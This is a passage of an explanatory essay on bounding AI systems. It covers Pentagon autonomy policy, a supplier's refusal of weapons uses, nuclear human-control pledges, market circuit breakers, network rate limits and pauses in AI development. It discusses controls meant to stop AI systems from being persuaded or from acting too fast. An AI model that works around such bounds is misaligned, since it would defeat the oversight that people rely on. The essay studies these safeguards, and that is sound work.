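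The safest bounds are therefore those that remove a power completely. No one can persuade, trick or pressure an AI into deleting backups on a disconnected disk. Few defensive powers can be removed this way, though, because an AI needs access to a system to protect it.

### Limits on weapons

Armed forces were writing bounds for machines well before today's AI. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers often speak as if humans had to stay in the loop, but that this isn't official policy.

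Most of the directive is about bounds like those the hospital set. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request further instructions. New autonomous weapons generally need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defences, such as those protecting a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption closely follows the timing argument, since people give up individual approval only where there is no time for it and the system is defending a particular place.

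The directive is also easy to change because it is a departmental policy, not a law. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive the special review in cases of urgent military need. A government is most likely to take either step in a crisis, when officials have the least time to think about what they are removing.

#### Who sets the limits

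A supplier can also set limits, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over whether it should. *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". On 1 September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we trust Anthropic". Two days later Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, replied that the label still applied to defence.

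The company knows more than a general about how its model fails, so it may be better at judging which uses are too dangerous. Its refusal also adds a safeguard that a reckless commander can't remove with an order. But nobody elected the company, and its terms could prevent a legitimate government from defending its citizens in a way they had voted for. One supplier's refusal also does little if the army can buy a similar model from another. A law would bind every supplier and commander, but a legislature would have to pass it.

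#### Nuclear weapons

Rivals have agreed on one bound. In Lima in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no inspections or penalties, so it depends on neither side wanting to hand that decision to a machine.

This bound leaves much room for AI elsewhere in the nuclear forces. Scharre describes an "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise. A safeguard against accidental launch can also hinder an authorised one. He thinks AI that detected missiles earlier and more reliably could give leaders more time to decide, but such a system would also influence their decisions.

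### Limits on speed itself

These bounds all apply to one side's systems. Another option is to slow every party at once, as financial exchanges have done since long before flash wars became a concern.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes, taking its loss for the day to almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. It regained most of the 600 points within roughly 20 minutes. Two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts when traders were already nervous. The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, were bets on the future level of another share index, the S&P 500. Fast trading programs passed contracts back and forth among themselves, trading 27,000 in 14 seconds, but hardly changed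 how many they held overall. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for a committee to decide anything, but the pause broke a loop in which programs were reacting to one another. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, some to a single cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

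Within weeks regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any large company's share that moved 10 per cent in five minutes, and later replaced it with price bands outside which a share can't trade. They also tightened the halts for the whole market, which the 2010 crash had been too small to trigger. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, stops again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

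A badly chosen limit can speed up a panic. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when shares fell 5 per cent and an early close at 7 per cent. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market shut. Shares hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the scheme. Two armies might likewise each try to gain as much as possible before a scheduled ceasefire.

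#### Whether such limits could bind an attacker

Trading halts work because every order passes through an exchange, which can refuse orders and cancel trades that should not have happened. Traders also want the market to survive. An attacker doesn't need the defender's permission to act, may not care what happens afterwards, and can do harm that nobody can undo. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone would impose one.

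Defenders can, however, set limits on their own networks. Suppose the hospital has 500 gigabytes of patient records and lets no more than 5 gigabytes an hour leave its network. Even an intruder working at machine speed would need 100 hours to take everything, and a person can notice within that time. The attacker can't avoid the limit because the records have to leave through equipment the hospital controls, just as an order has to pass through the exchange. The limit won't help against an intruder who wants to destroy the records or needs only one of them.

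Each government could build a delay into its retaliation. If two countries program their defences to shoot down missiles immediately but wait an hour before striking back, a false alarm on one side can't set off dozens of exchanges in a minute. A country whose forces can survive a first strike might adopt the delay even if its rival doesn't, but one that expects to lose its weapons would be much less willing.

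#### Slowing development

In 2026, several people and companies proposed applying the same idea at an earlier stage, by slowing AI development. Anthropic's later assessment of its incidents supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing, so that alignment and security can mature faster than capabilities. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has also said pacing would make sense. A limit on development can't slow an attack that is already under way, but it gives people more time to find the gaps in their bounds before more capable systems do.

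It also needs something like the exchange's power to refuse an order. In September, OpenAI on its own paused training of its most capable models, then resumed after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, and advertised that the new model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work. Anthropic was days away from going public. Each company had said it favoured a slower pace, but neither could make the other slow down.
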